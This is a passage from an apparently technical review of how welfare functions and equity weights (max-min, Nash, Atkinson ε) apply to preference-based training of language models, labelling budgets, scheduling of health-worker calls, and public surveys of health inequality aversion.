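*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) keeps the max-min objective but changes how the reward models learn. Max-min relies heavily on the reward model for the worst-off group, and if that group is small, its reward model has the least data. The usual bound on a reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, the minority's reward model learns from only 100, and its error bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000.

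Their remedy is to let the groups share part of the reward model. A common layer represents each output as a small number of traits, and each group has its own weights on those traits. Two groups might disagree about how long a maths explanation should be but agree about what makes it correct. The common layer can learn about correctness from everybody's choices, so the minority's comparisons are needed only to determine the minority's weights.

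Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews, maths problems and single-turn dialogue, using simulated groups for the first two. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mainly about positive sentiment and somewhat about length. In the maths task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score on these two tasks under ordinary max-min training and max-min training with shared traits.

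| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, ordinary | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not given | not given | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true rewards instead of estimates, max-min training gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Errors in the reward models therefore substantially lowered the minority's results under both methods, although both were designed to help whichever group was worst off.

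Sharing traits helped at every minority size on the review task. On the maths task it helped for minorities of up to 10%, but ordinary max-min did better at 15% and 20%. Perhaps a group with enough data does better without a common layer that mostly reflects other people's choices. But the maths scores didn't reliably rise with more data. Ordinary max-min did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% one, and the scores with shared traits tended to fall as the minority grew. Chance variation between training runs could explain much of this pattern, so I wouldn't infer a precise threshold from it.

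Max-min training also has to identify the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a sufficient number of comparisons for doing so. This number grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of the gap between that group and the next, so halving the measure multiplies the number by 16. An Atkinson function with a moderate ε depends less on getting the order exactly right, because groups with almost the same level of benefit receive almost the same weight, and confusing them changes little.

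Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference when they varied the welfare function and kept the reward model fixed. In Mukherjee and colleagues' work, changing the reward models under a fixed welfare function often made a large difference. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but both results suggest that a developer should check the accuracy of each group's reward model before worrying about ε.

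### Guarantees for different welfare functions

A developer might prefer one welfare function because it needs less data than another. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) address this in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, a theoretical paper on training one policy from several groups' choices. In their example, half the population gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The options tie in pooled comparisons and in average reward, which is 0.5 for each. Nash and max-min both choose B, because A and C each give half the population a reward of 0. Any other level of inequality aversion ε above zero also selects B.

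A policy that tossed a coin between A and C would also give each group an expected reward of 0.5. An ex ante prioritarian would consider it as good as B, while an ex post prioritarian would still prefer B. Zhong and colleagues avoid this case in their analysis of rewards by considering only policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt.

Their algorithm first fits all the groups' reward models together, using shared traits, and finds a range of models that fit each group's choices reasonably well. It then scores every policy under the least favourable combination of models in those ranges and picks the policy with the highest score. This approach, which researchers call pessimism, stops the algorithm from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data on its outputs. Pessimism is caution about measurement and does not imply priority for the worse off, since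 a utilitarian could use it too.

For Nash welfare, they prove that the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of

√[(r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of comparisons from each group, M is the number of groups, d is the number of measured features of an output, r is the number of shared traits, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The multiple depends partly on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's outputs. Quadrupling n halves the bound. Adding groups shrinks the middle term because their comparisons also help to learn the shared traits.

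Zhong and colleagues apply the same method to utilitarian and max-min aggregation. A bound of this kind carries over because, if the estimate of every group's average reward is wrong by at most 0.1, the estimates of the overall average and the minimum are also wrong by at most 0.1. On this evidence, a developer has no strong statistical reason to prefer one of the three rules.

Nash welfare is sensitive to small errors when a group's reward is near zero. Suppose two groups' rewards are estimated at 1 and 0.01, which gives a geometric mean of 0.1. If the second group's reward is really 0.04, the geometric mean should be 0.2, so an error of 0.03 has halved the score. Zhong and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant that keeps every reward safely positive, and they acknowledge that different constants may lead to different best policies. With a large constant, the guarantee may apply to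 a rule that gives the worse off very little priority.

The theory also assumes that every group supplies the same number of comparisons. In practice, a minority group usually supplies fewer, which brings back the problem that Mukherjee and colleagues studied.

### Floors instead of weights

A developer can also protect people by setting a minimum benefit for each person or group. As described earlier, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such floors act like extra weights on the people they protect. They assume that a person's benefit is a weighted sum of an output's features, such as its length or warmth. They summarise a policy by its impact, which is its average effect on those features compared with choosing at random between two options. Each person's benefit is then a linear function of the impact.

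The possible impacts form a convex set, since any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Standard linear programming algorithms can therefore find the best policy with floors. The plain average is simpler. Aouad and colleagues show that, with linear rewards, only the direction of the average preference matters, because adjusting the strength of the training penalty compensates for a difference in the preference's size.

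The earlier three-policy example shows how floors relate to weights. Policy P gives rewards of 0.90 to group A and 0.50 to group B, Q gives 0.85 and 0.65, and R gives 0.70 and 0.70. Group A has 80% of the users. Suppose the developer sets a floor for group B's average reward and can mix policies by choosing one at random for each answer.

| Floor for group B | Best mixture | Group A | Group B | Average | Implied weight on group B |
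|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | P only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.820 | 1 |
| 0.60 | One third P, two thirds Q | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 1.33 |
| 0.68 | 40% Q, 60% R | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.744 | 12 |

Up to a floor of 0.65, each 0.01 increase in the floor lowers average reward by less than 0.001. Above 0.65, each 0.01 increase lowers it by 0.022, more than thirty times as much. A developer who chose 0.68 because it sounded reasonable would be counting group B's gains twelve times as much as group A's, perhaps without realising it. Using a floor means the developer doesn't have to choose ε, but choosing the floor still involves judging how much to sacrifice for the worse off.

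A floor also gives no extra weight to anyone above it, so it fits the sufficientist view better than the prioritarian one. The highest floor that everyone can meet at once is the max-min level. If the developer sets the floor there, the method picks the max-min policy with the highest total benefit.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to four sets of real choices: between kidney patients, recipients of donated food, groups of people in trolley problems, and answers from language models. They describe the effect of floors in most detail for the language-model data, which come from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. Both the utilitarian policy and ordinary RLHF left some of these people worse off than random choice would. Floors removed the losses below the chosen minimum, but higher floors reduced the average benefit more.

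A few people accounted for most of this loss. Leaving one of them out of the data would remove that person's floor and make everyone else better off, so developers have an incentive to exclude the people the floor is supposed to protect. Developers might also misidentify these people. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's choices into two halves and used each half to estimate everyone's effects on everyone else. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 in the kidney data, but only 0.39 in the language-model data and 0.08 in the trolley data. Setting floors for groups instead of individuals would reduce the influence of unusual people, but it would allow large losses for some members of a group whose average was acceptable.

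In the kidney and trolley data, respondents chose what should happen to other people, and most of them were presumably not waiting for a kidney. Their "benefit" measures how closely the policy follows their moral views. Protecting the worst-off respondent therefore means limiting how often the policy goes against that person's views, which could help or harm the sickest patients. To apply a prioritarian argument to kidney allocation, an analyst would have to measure the patients' own health.

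### Misreporting preferences

Rules that depend on the strength of people's preferences give them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two people each gain 1 from an answer and a third loses 1.5. A utilitarian would choose the answer, but the third person could block it by claiming a loss of 3. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Zhong and colleagues note later findings that training with a welfare function is not generally strategyproof.

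Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a family of strategyproof rules, under which people gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. For each question, the developer asks each person only which of two answers they prefer, and never makes an answer less likely when more people favour it. Exaggerating does not help because the rules ignore how strongly people prefer an answer. One such rule is random dictatorship, which decides each question by following one person chosen at random. A single trained model can match its average results exactly, or as closely as the developer wants. Ordinary RLHF is also strategyproof in the limiting case of perfectly consistent raters, if the training questions match the questions users ask.

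Ignoring strength has a cost. With equal chances for everyone, random dictatorship gave up the following share of the highest achievable total benefit:

| Data | Loss of total benefit |
|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% |

These percentages measure the loss from preventing misreporting, not from protecting the worst off. In theory, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100% when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite, which is when a minority most needs protection.

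Equity weights make the problem harder because an indirect weight rises as a person's level of benefit falls. People could then gain influence by appearing worse off than they are, as well as by exaggerating what they want. A strategyproof vote removes both incentives by discarding the information that an Atkinson function needs. A developer who wants indirect weights would do better to measure benefit from records that users can't easily change, such as task success rates or health statistics, than from users' own reports.

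### Balancing criteria instead of people

Some training methods use the same mathematics for a different purpose. *Projection Optimization* (2025) combines several rewards for one output, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, using a weighted power function like Atkinson's. Suppose one answer scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.30 for harmlessness, while another scores 0.55 for both. The first has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55. At ε = 1, the second has the higher combined score, 0.55 against 0.52, because the function penalises the first answer's low harmlessness score.

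Combining criteria in this way does not give priority to worse-off people, although it resembles prioritarian aggregation. If group A receives answers that score 0.80 on both criteria and group B receives answers that score 0.30 on both, the combined scores are 0.80 and 0.30 whatever the value of ε. A developer who then averages over users does nothing to address the gap between the groups. Wang and colleagues' transformation, discussed earlier, has the same limitation when a developer applies it to criteria instead of groups.

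*Projection Optimization* also extends its method to several groups, where the formula could express priority for people. The paper suggests that developers could learn the function's parameters from supervised and preference data. This makes sense for criteria, because people's choices between answers reveal how they trade helpfulness against harmlessness. But those choices can't reveal ε for groups, because someone who picks the better of two answers for themselves doesn't show how much of their own benefit they would give up to improve another group's answers.

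### The middle of the scale

Most of these experiments test the ends of the scale. Chakraborty and colleagues compared pooled training with max-min, and Mukherjee and colleagues compared two versions of max-min. Bakker and colleagues drew ε at random from a continuous range while collecting their training data, but their final comparison used only 0, 1 and infinity. None of the three tested a value from a survey of the public. Rawat notes that some links between social choice theory and methods such as MaxMin-RLHF are not yet settled practice.

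Park and colleagues did try intermediate values, including 5 and 10, in their study of how many questions an assistant should ask. They calculated the best number of questions from known preferences, without training a reward model or a policy. Their function is also ex post because it transforms the benefit each user actually receives, whereas max-min training compares groups' average rewards. A setting that worked well in one of these studies therefore might not suit the other.

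The amount of computation required may be one reason for the gap. *Projection Optimization* points out that a standard approach requires retraining the whole model for every new way of combining rewards. Selecting among finished outputs, as Bakker and colleagues did, takes much less computation. A researcher could fit the groups' reward models once, fix their zero points with an outside measure, and select from the same set of outputs at several values of ε. People from each group could then rate the results. The test would need questions on which the groups' interests conflict, since otherwise every rule might choose the same output again.

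Testing only ε = 0 and max-min can miss the policy that most people would want. In the three-policy example, that test would compare P with R and leave out Q, which has the highest score at both the Dutch and English medians.

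## Experiments that weight a scarce resource: human feedback and health workers' calls

Equity weights can also be used to divide a scarce resource. Ding and colleagues used them to divide human feedback, with values of ε up to 6, slightly above the Dutch median of 5.36 for health. Another team used welfare functions to choose the rules for who gets a phone call from a health worker.

### Dividing a labelling budget

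Human feedback is expensive, so developers often use a language model to predict what a person would choose. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. A developer who can afford to check only one prediction in five has to decide which people's predicted choices to check.

Ding and colleagues call their method Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition. It starts with written profiles of several dozen people and several hundred pairs of answers for each. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, estimates the probability p that the person would prefer the first answer in a pair. Asking the person reveals the true choice Y, which is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. Each person's level of benefit is

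U = 1 − average of (p − Y)².

The average covers all of that person's pairs, and a pair counts as error-free once the person has answered it. U therefore measures how accurately the training data represent the person's preferences, not how useful the assistant is to them or how well their life is going.

The method adds up everyone's benefit after an Atkinson-type transformation of U + 0.5, with an additional fixed weight for members of a chosen group. One more human label then raises the total by approximately

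(s / M) × w × (U + 0.5)^(−ε).

Here s is the error that the label should remove, M is the number of pairs for that person, and w is the fixed group weight. (Ding and colleagues write the exponent as ρ − 1, which equals −ε.) The factor w is a direct equity weight, and the last factor is an indirect one. The direct weight need not express concern for disadvantage. In Ding and colleagues' example, the developer of a teaching assistant gives more weight to users who like guided questions than to users who want brief answers.

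Suppose one person has U = 0.82 and a pair with an expected error of 0.30, while another has U = 0.77 and a pair with an expected error of 0.25. With ε = 0 and equal group weights, the first person gets the label. With ε = 6, the second person's expected error counts about 1.26 times as much, so their weighted error is 0.315 and they get the label. Doubling the second person's group weight instead would also give them the label, as long as their expected error was above 0.15.

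The developer can't know s before asking, so the method estimates it from the predictions of three larger language models. If their average prediction is μ, then

s = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The first term is large when the small model's probability is far from the larger models' average, and the second is large when that average is close to 0.5. If the small model gives a probability of 0.9 and the larger ones average 0.3, the expected error is 0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57.

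The method collects the label with the highest value, updates that person's U, and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that no other selection gives a higher estimated total than this greedy procedure. For any one person, each further label removes no more error than the one before and starts from a higher level of benefit, so its value never rises. Taking the largest available value each time therefore collects the most valuable labels. The proof applies only to the estimates, so the method can still overlook someone if all the larger models mispredict that person's preferences, whatever the value of ε.

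### The effect of each weight

The main tests used Roleplay, a dataset of synthetic people whose preferences also came from a language model. Ding and colleagues used four regional collections of 67 to 77 people, with about 615 pairs each. The budget covered 20% of the pairs. They chose the target group, about a tenth of the people, at random. This setup is enough to test how a group weight works, but it can't show whether such weights help real disadvantaged users.

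The table gives average U, as a percentage, for the African collection. The worst-served tenth is the tenth with the lowest scores after the labels are added, so its members can change from row to row.

| Labels and weights | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Labels chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| ε = 0, no group weight | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
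| ε = 6, target group counts double | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Same weights, all errors known in advance | 96.7 | 95.1 | 99.6 |

Even with ε = 0, doubling the target group's direct weight had a large effect. It raised the group's score by 9 to 10 points in the four collections, almost to 100. The group received over a third of the budget, and by my calculation, human labels then covered more than 70% of its members' pairs but less than 15% of everyone else's. A weight of 2 thus gave the group nearly five times as much feedback per person as everyone else, presumably because many pairs had similar expected errors and doubling the weight moved a large number of them past the cutoff together.

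This left other people worse off. The differences that Ding and colleagues report imply that the average fell by 0.5 to 0.8 points and the figure for the worst-served tenth by 1.1 to 2.1. A direct weight stays the same as its group catches up, so the method kept collecting labels for people whose data were already far more accurate than anyone else's.

The indirect weight had a much smaller effect. Raising ε from 0 to 6 without a group weight improved the worst-served tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. The indirect weight mainly limited the effect of the direct weight. When the target group counted double, raising ε to 6 cut that group's gain to about 4 points and restored 1.2 to 1.5 points to the worst-served tenth. For example, if the target group scored 0.99 and everyone else scored 0.90, ε = 6 would reduce the target group's effective weight from 2 to about 1.4.

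Weighting a group directly can miss the worst-served people, even when the developer chooses the group because it is the worst served. Ding and colleagues repeated the test, targeting the tenth of people with the lowest estimated scores at the start. Compared with no weights, doubling that group's weight and setting ε to 6 raised its score by 3.3 to 3.8 points. But the score of the worst-served tenth after the allocation was 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than with no weights, because other people had taken the original group's place at the bottom. A developer who doesn't update a list of disadvantaged groups could cause the same problem.

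In theory, either kind of weight can do more than it did here. Ding and colleagues prove that if a budget can meet a set of minimum standards for separate groups, some set of fixed group weights will meet them with the smallest possible loss of average accuracy. The right weights depend on the data, and doubling one group's weight may not be enough. They also prove that if a single allocation has the highest minimum score, a high enough ε selects it whatever the group weights are, but the proof guarantees this only at extreme values of ε. With 100 people, ten of whom count double, and minimum scores of 0.870 and 0.869 under the two best allocations, ε would have to exceed about 6,400.

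### Why ε = 6 changed so little

In the African collection, people started with an average score of 0.82, and the worst-served tenth with 0.77. Adding 0.5 gives 1.32 and 1.27, which differ by only 4%. Raising their ratio to the sixth power gives the worst-served tenth a weight of about 1.25. Matching the factor of 2 that the target group received would require an ε of nearly 19. The weight also falls during the allocation, reaching about 1.13 once the scores are 0.90 and 0.875.

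Even without an equity weight (ε = 0), the method raised the average for the worst-served tenth of people by 10.5 points in this collection, compared with 8.5 for everyone. When the small model predicts someone badly, it leaves more large errors to correct, so each label does more good and even a utilitarian would favour that person.

The weight of 1.25 also depends on where the scale starts, as weights for reward models do. A model that always answered 50%, whatever the input, would score 0.75, and the worst-served tenth started barely above that. If we measured benefit as the improvement over 0.75 and added no constant, the starting levels would be about 0.07 and 0.02. The worst-served tenth would then have a weight of more than 3 at ε = 1 and more than 1,000 at ε = 6.

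Ding and colleagues conclude that choosing the constant, which was 0.5, is also part of setting priorities. They varied it from 0.1 to 1.0 while keeping ε at 6 and the target group's weight doubled. By my calculation, raising the constant across that range lowers the initial weight on the worst-served tenth in the African collection from about 1.38 to 1.17. That tenth's final score fell from 87.3 to 87.0, while the target group's rose from 93.8 to 95.0. A developer who announced only that ε was 6 would leave out information people need to understand the policy.

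The same ε should have a larger effect when the initial gap is wider. Ding and colleagues also ran a test on OpinionQA, a dataset of real people's answers to multiple-choice opinion questions. They used 3,130 respondents from four regions of the United States. Midwestern respondents started with an average score of 43%, and the worst-served tenth with 24%. At ε = 6, the worst-served tenth therefore gets a weight of about 3.9.

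In all four regions, setting ε to 6 and doubling a random target group's weight raised the worst-served tenth's score by 0.9 to 3.3 points and lowered the average score by 0.4 to 0.5 points. The same two changes had lowered the worst-served tenth's score in three of the four synthetic collections. This difference fits the calculation, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of ε because both weights changed at once.

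With better information about errors, the method would have helped the worst-served respondents far more. Ding and colleagues calculated the best allocation for a planner who knew every error in advance. With both weights, this allocation would raise the worst-served tenth to 59–61%, compared with 42–44% without them, while the average would stay the same to two decimal places. The average would not fall because the small model was confidently wrong too often for the budget to cover all of its worst errors, so the planner could correct the worst-served people's errors first without wasting any labels. The actual method had to estimate the errors and raised that tenth to only 40–43%.

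### What remained after training

A more accurate dataset does not guarantee a better assistant. Ding and colleagues filled in the remaining 80% of the labels with the small model's predictions, then trained policies on the labels by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to fit recorded choices without first building a separate reward model. They tested how well each policy predicted choices between new pairs of answers.

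They compared four combinations of weights on two of the synthetic collections. For people whose profiles were in the training data, the average score, the worst-served tenth's score and the target group's score each varied by at most 0.13 points. At ε = 0, doubling the target group's weight made that group's training data 9 to 10 points more accurate, but the group's score after training was 0.1 points lower in both collections. Differences this small could easily be chance variation between training runs.

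Part of the explanation is that a labelled pair automatically counts as perfect when measuring the data, whereas the trained policy has to apply what it learned to pairs it has not seen. There was also little room for improvement, because replacing all of the small model's guesses with true choices raised the policy's average score by only 1.4 to 1.9 points. Labels from one person may also help the policy predict another's choices, since it improved by similar amounts for people who were not in the training data. If so, directing more labels to a group matters less than measuring the data alone would suggest.

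The choice of which pairs to label had a clearer effect than the weights. On the same two collections, Ding and colleagues' method produced average scores at least 0.37 points higher than random selection. Using both weights and only a fifth of the labels, it achieved 75% to 86% of the possible improvement in the average. That figure fell to about 30% in a repeat of the test with Llama-3.1-8B, a model that had more room to improve. A developer who promises a group better service should therefore measure how well the trained policy performs for that group, because the group's share of the labelling budget is a poor indicator of it.

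### Deciding who gets a call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends weekly recorded phone messages about maternal and child health. Health workers also call some recipients to encourage them to keep listening, but there are too many to call them all. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) simulated a 12-week programme with 2,100 recipients and 210 calls a week.

In their model, each recipient's engagement is either high or low in any given week, and the probability that it changes by the next week depends on whether a health worker calls. A good schedule avoids calling people who would listen anyway or whom a call would not influence. This kind of problem is called a restless multi-armed bandit, "restless" because people's engagement can change even when nobody calls them.

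Finding the best schedule is computationally intractable, so planners use a score called the Whittle index. A person's score is the bonus for not calling them that would make the planner indifferent between calling and not calling. Each week, the health workers call the 210 people with the highest scores.

By default, the planner counts each week of high engagement as 1, whoever the recipient is. A programmer could favour people on low incomes by counting each of their high-engagement weeks as 2. This direct equity weight has a hard-to-predict effect on who gets called, because the schedule also depends on how people respond to calls. It may change little if calls rarely affect that group's engagement.

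Verma and colleagues designed the Social Choice Language Model so that health workers could state their priorities in ordinary language, such as "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, turns the request into a reward function. This function is a short computer program that assigns a value to each recipient's engagement, rather than a reward model fitted to people's choices. The language model writes four drafts, receives simulations of the schedules they produce, and picks the best draft as the starting point for the next round. Five rounds produce 20 drafts.

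A separate program then selects the final draft. For each clause of the request, it scores every draft by how much it improves on the default schedule with respect to that clause. The user chooses a utilitarian, Nash or max-min function to combine each draft's scores.

Balancing requests, like combining helpfulness with harmlessness, gives no priority to worse-off people as such. If a health worker asked to prioritise high-income recipients and older ones, max-min would protect the high-income group as strongly as it would a low-income group. Verma and colleagues tested requests of this kind. Any priority for disadvantaged people has to come from the wording of the request, which acts as a direct weight.

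### Separating drafting from selection

An earlier system, the Decision-Language Model, had a language model both write the drafts and choose among them. When a request named two groups, it sometimes strongly favoured one and sometimes chose a draft when another would have been better for both. On fully synthetic data, its selections left the less favoured group 7.8% worse off on average than under the default schedule, even though the user had asked to prioritise both.

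Verma and colleagues compared the systems on 12 two-part requests, each in 15 simulated programmes. With every welfare function, the separate selector did better than the earlier system on both the two groups' combined gain and the smaller of their gains. The earlier system still did worse when worked examples were added to its instructions. The utilitarian and max-min selectors differed much more in the combined gain than in the smaller gain, which suggests that max-min protected the less favoured group slightly better but at a large loss in total improvement. The Nash function performed much like the utilitarian one.

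They also tested whether the selector could avoid side effects. In one simulation, prioritising people on low incomes had reduced engagement among highly educated recipients, whom the request did not mention. Users can add a clause asking the system to leave the distribution across other characteristics unchanged. The table covers one-part and two-part requests, with the utilitarian function in the separate selector. A larger side effect means more engagement moved between groups that the request did not mention.

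| Who selects the draft | Extra clause against side effects | Combined gain of prioritised groups | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Separate selector | No | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Separate selector | Yes | 15.4% | 0.10 |

When the language model made the selection, the extra clause removed the benefit to the prioritised groups and barely reduced the side effects. The separate selector cut the side effects by about two thirds and also appears to have increased the prioritised groups' gain. That increase may be due to chance, different drafts or errors in the scores, because adding a second aim should not improve a selector's performance on its first if the scores are accurate and the drafts are the same.

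Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is within a factor α of the truth, the welfare of the selected draft falls short of the best available by at most a fraction 1 − α². With α = 0.9, the maximum loss is 19%. The bound holds for every value of ε, but it is weak when gains are small, because mistaking a 1% gain for a 3% gain is an error by a factor of three. It also requires positive scores, and a draft that harms a group has a negative score. With negative scores, the Nash rule could favour a draft that harms both groups, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

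The size of these gains is weak evidence of what would happen in practice. Verma and colleagues took the recipients' characteristics and their behaviour without calls from anonymised ARMMAN data. Health workers had made too few calls for a reliable estimate of the calls' effects, so the researchers simulated these effects and made them depend on age, income and education. They did not use the system to schedule any real calls.

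### What an open selector makes visible

The design makes choices easier to audit, even if the simulated gains are unreliable. With a separate selector, an auditor can see the aims, each draft's score on each aim and the formula that combined them, whereas nobody can state the rule a language model followed when it picked a draft. The auditor could also rerun the selection with a different ε to find out which groups would have gained or lost. Verma and colleagues point out that users can give each clause an importance score, so a programme could record that it had counted low income twice as much as old age and explain why.

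A developer of a conversational assistant could use a similar selector to choose among several trained policies, if they could reliably measure how much each group benefits. The people affected could then dispute the weights without having to understand the training.

Even with an open selector, important choices still depend on the language model. The model's code defines "low income", and the selector can only choose from the drafts the model provides. If none of the 20 drafts treats both groups well, max-min will return the least bad one. In the more accurate version of the system, the language model also writes the reward functions that the selector uses to score each clause, so an auditor would need to check these as well as the final formula.

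Verma and colleagues let the user choose the welfare function, but that choice also needs a justification. A health worker has no obvious way of knowing how much total engagement the recipients, or the public, would give up for a more even distribution of calls.

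## What the public says when asked to trade total health for equality

The Dutch median ε of 5.36 and the English median of 10.95 both come from the benefit trade-off question, the method health economists use most often to estimate inequality aversion. Respondents choose repeatedly between a programme that favours the better-off group and one that favours the worse-off group.

### Seven choices and a switching point

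In June 2025, Robson and colleagues asked 1,101 Dutch adults which of two programmes the government should adopt. They told participants that the healthiest fifth of the population (Group H) could expect 74 healthy years and the least healthy fifth (Group L) could expect 62. The programmes cost the same and affected only these two groups.

In every question, Programme A gave each person in Group L three extra healthy years and each person in Group H seven, a total of ten, and left a gap of 16 years between the groups. Programme B always gave Group H three years, but its benefit to Group L shrank from one question to the next.

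| Question | B's gain for Group L | B's total gain (A's is 10) | Gap after B (16 after A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

In question 1, programme B is better for both total health and equality. From question 3 onwards, choosing B means giving up some total health. In question 6, Group L gets three years either way, and Group H gets four fewer years under B than under A. In question 7, B is worse for both groups but still leaves a smaller gap than A.

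A typical respondent starts with B and later changes to A. The switching point is the gain for Group L at which the respondent finds the two programmes equally good. The median Dutch respondent chose B four times and then A three times, so Robson and colleagues put the switching point at 4.5 years, halfway between the gains in questions 4 and 5. At that point B's total gain is 7.5 years, 2.5 less than A's, so the respondent is willing to give up 2.5 healthy years for every pair of people, one from each group.

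If the programmes are equally good, they must have the same equally distributed equivalent. Programme A leaves the groups with 65 and 81 healthy years, and programme B leaves them with 66.5 and 77, so ε must satisfy

65^(1−ε) + 81^(1−ε) = 66.5^(1−ε) + 77^(1−ε).

Solving the equation numerically gives ε = 5.36. (The two sides are also equal at ε = 1, but the formula doesn't apply there.) For these groups, ε = 5.36 implies the equity weight of 2.6 mentioned earlier.

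### How much one answer matters

Small changes in the switching point have large effects on ε:

| Answers | Healthy years given up | ε | Weight on Group L |
|---|---|---|---|
| B three times, then A | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| B four times, then A | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| B four times, "equally good", then A | 3.0 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| B five times, then A | 3.5 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| B five times, "equally good", then A | 4.0 | Infinite | Unlimited |

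This is because Group H always gets four fewer years under programme B than under A, while B's advantage for Group L shrinks towards zero. Someone with a switching point of 4.5 treats 1.5 years for Group L as worth four years for Group H, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio rises to 4 at a switching point of 4 and to 8 at 3.5, and at 3 no finite ratio is large enough. The weights in the table are slightly lower than these ratios because they apply to the groups' levels before either programme takes effect.

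The median English respondent chose B five times, once more than the median Dutch respondent, and that one answer doubles ε and raises the weight from 2.6 to 6.9. Choosing B five times was also the most common response in the Netherlands, given by 25% of the participants in the main analysis. If another tenth of them had done the same instead of switching earlier, the Dutch median would have equalled the English one.

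The published confidence intervals can make the estimates look more precise than they are. The 95% interval for the Dutch median runs from 5.36 to 5.36. It has no width because few people answer "equally good", so the median can take only a few values, and resampling the data almost always gives the same one. When Robson and colleagues repeated the questions with the groups labelled as rich and poor, the median was again 5.36, but the interval extended up to 10.95.

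### Estimates from four countries

The English estimate comes from *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed the public online and weighted the 244 usable responses to match the population by age, gender, income and education. *Incorporating Concern for Health Equity Into Resource Allocation Decisions* (Yang, Katumba and colleagues, 2022) adapted the questions for face-to-face interviews in central Uganda. Two papers report online surveys conducted in the United States in 2023. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) obtained 440 valid responses, and *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) obtained 1,290. The drug company Genentech funded the larger survey and employed one of the researchers.

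| Survey | Valid responses | Healthy years shown (worse-off, better-off) | Times the median respondent chose B | Median ε | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 244 | 62, 74 | 5 | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| Uganda | 165 | 60, 68 | 5 | 14.70 | 6.3 |
| US, Slejko and colleagues | 1,290 | 59, 69 | 5 | 12.12 | 6.7 |
| US, Shimamoto and colleagues | 440 | 58, 72 | 5 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Netherlands | 472 | 62, 74 | 4 | 5.36 | 2.6 |

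The median respondents in England, Uganda and both American surveys gave identical answers, choosing B five times and then A twice. Their values of ε differ only because the researchers showed them different starting levels, and the same trade-off implies a higher ε when the two groups start closer together. Uganda's much higher ε is therefore not evidence that Ugandans are more averse to inequality than Americans.

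Some of those starting levels were rough guesses. Yang and colleagues assumed that each fifth of Uganda's population could expect two more healthy years than the next poorer fifth, guided by estimates from Malawi. Shimamoto and colleagues had no direct American figures by income when they designed their survey, so they estimated them from related data and the gap in the UK.

An older English survey shows the same pattern even more clearly. Its respondents compared social classes with life expectancies of 73 and 78 years, and the systematic review *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) reports an ε of 28.9. That implies a weight of 6.8 at those life expectancies, much like the others, but a weight of 166 at levels of 62 and 74.

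People may think the worse-off group should get about seven times the weight whatever the size of the gap. Or, as Slejko and colleagues warn, they may pay little attention to the gap and respond mainly to the gains, which were the same in all five surveys in the table. Either way, applying an ε estimated from one gap to another is risky, because the Atkinson function assumes that people respond to the ratio between the groups. A fair test would show different gaps to random halves of the same population, and these comparisons between countries can't replace it.

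Estimates from other countries vary even more. Robson and colleagues cite median ε values of 3.52 in Norway, 13.9 in Japan and 27.16 in Australia. The researchers in Norway did not identify the groups by income. In Canada, the median respondent would have accepted less health for everyone to narrow the gap, a preference that no value of ε can represent.

### Whose answers count

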